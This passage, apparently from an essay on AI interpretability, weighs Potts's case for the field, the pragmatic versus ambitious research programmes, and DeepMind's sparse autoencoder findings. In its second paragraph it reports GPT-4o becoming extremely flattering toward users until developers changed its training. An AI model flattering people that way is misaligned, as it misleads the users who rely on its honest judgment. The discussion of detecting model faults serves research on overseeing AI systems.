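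Potts has a stronger reply to the complaint that the field has improved nothing. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used their study of a network's inner layers to design a better image classifier, and later studies of attention led to better language models. This reply depends partly on Potts's broad definition of interpretability, which also includes informal analysis of how networks behave.

Potts conceded in August 2025 that interpretability had no success story in safety. When GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed its behaviour, and developers fixed it by changing the training and instructions. As far as the public knows, neither circuit analysis nor a warning from inside the model played a part. Potts would rely mainly on adversarial testing for now and invest in interpretability for the time when such tests begin to fail. The Sonnet 4.5 case, a month later, was arguably a first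 instance of this.

More cases like it would favour the pragmatic programme, especially if an internal method beat questioning the model with equal resources on a fault that nobody had planted. The ambitious programme needs a different kind of result, such as researchers working out a mechanism in a current large model and using it to predict a failure that extensive testing had missed. It would also gain support if further work steadily reduced the share of a model's behaviour left unexplained. DeepMind's team saw no sign of such progress with sparse autoencoders.
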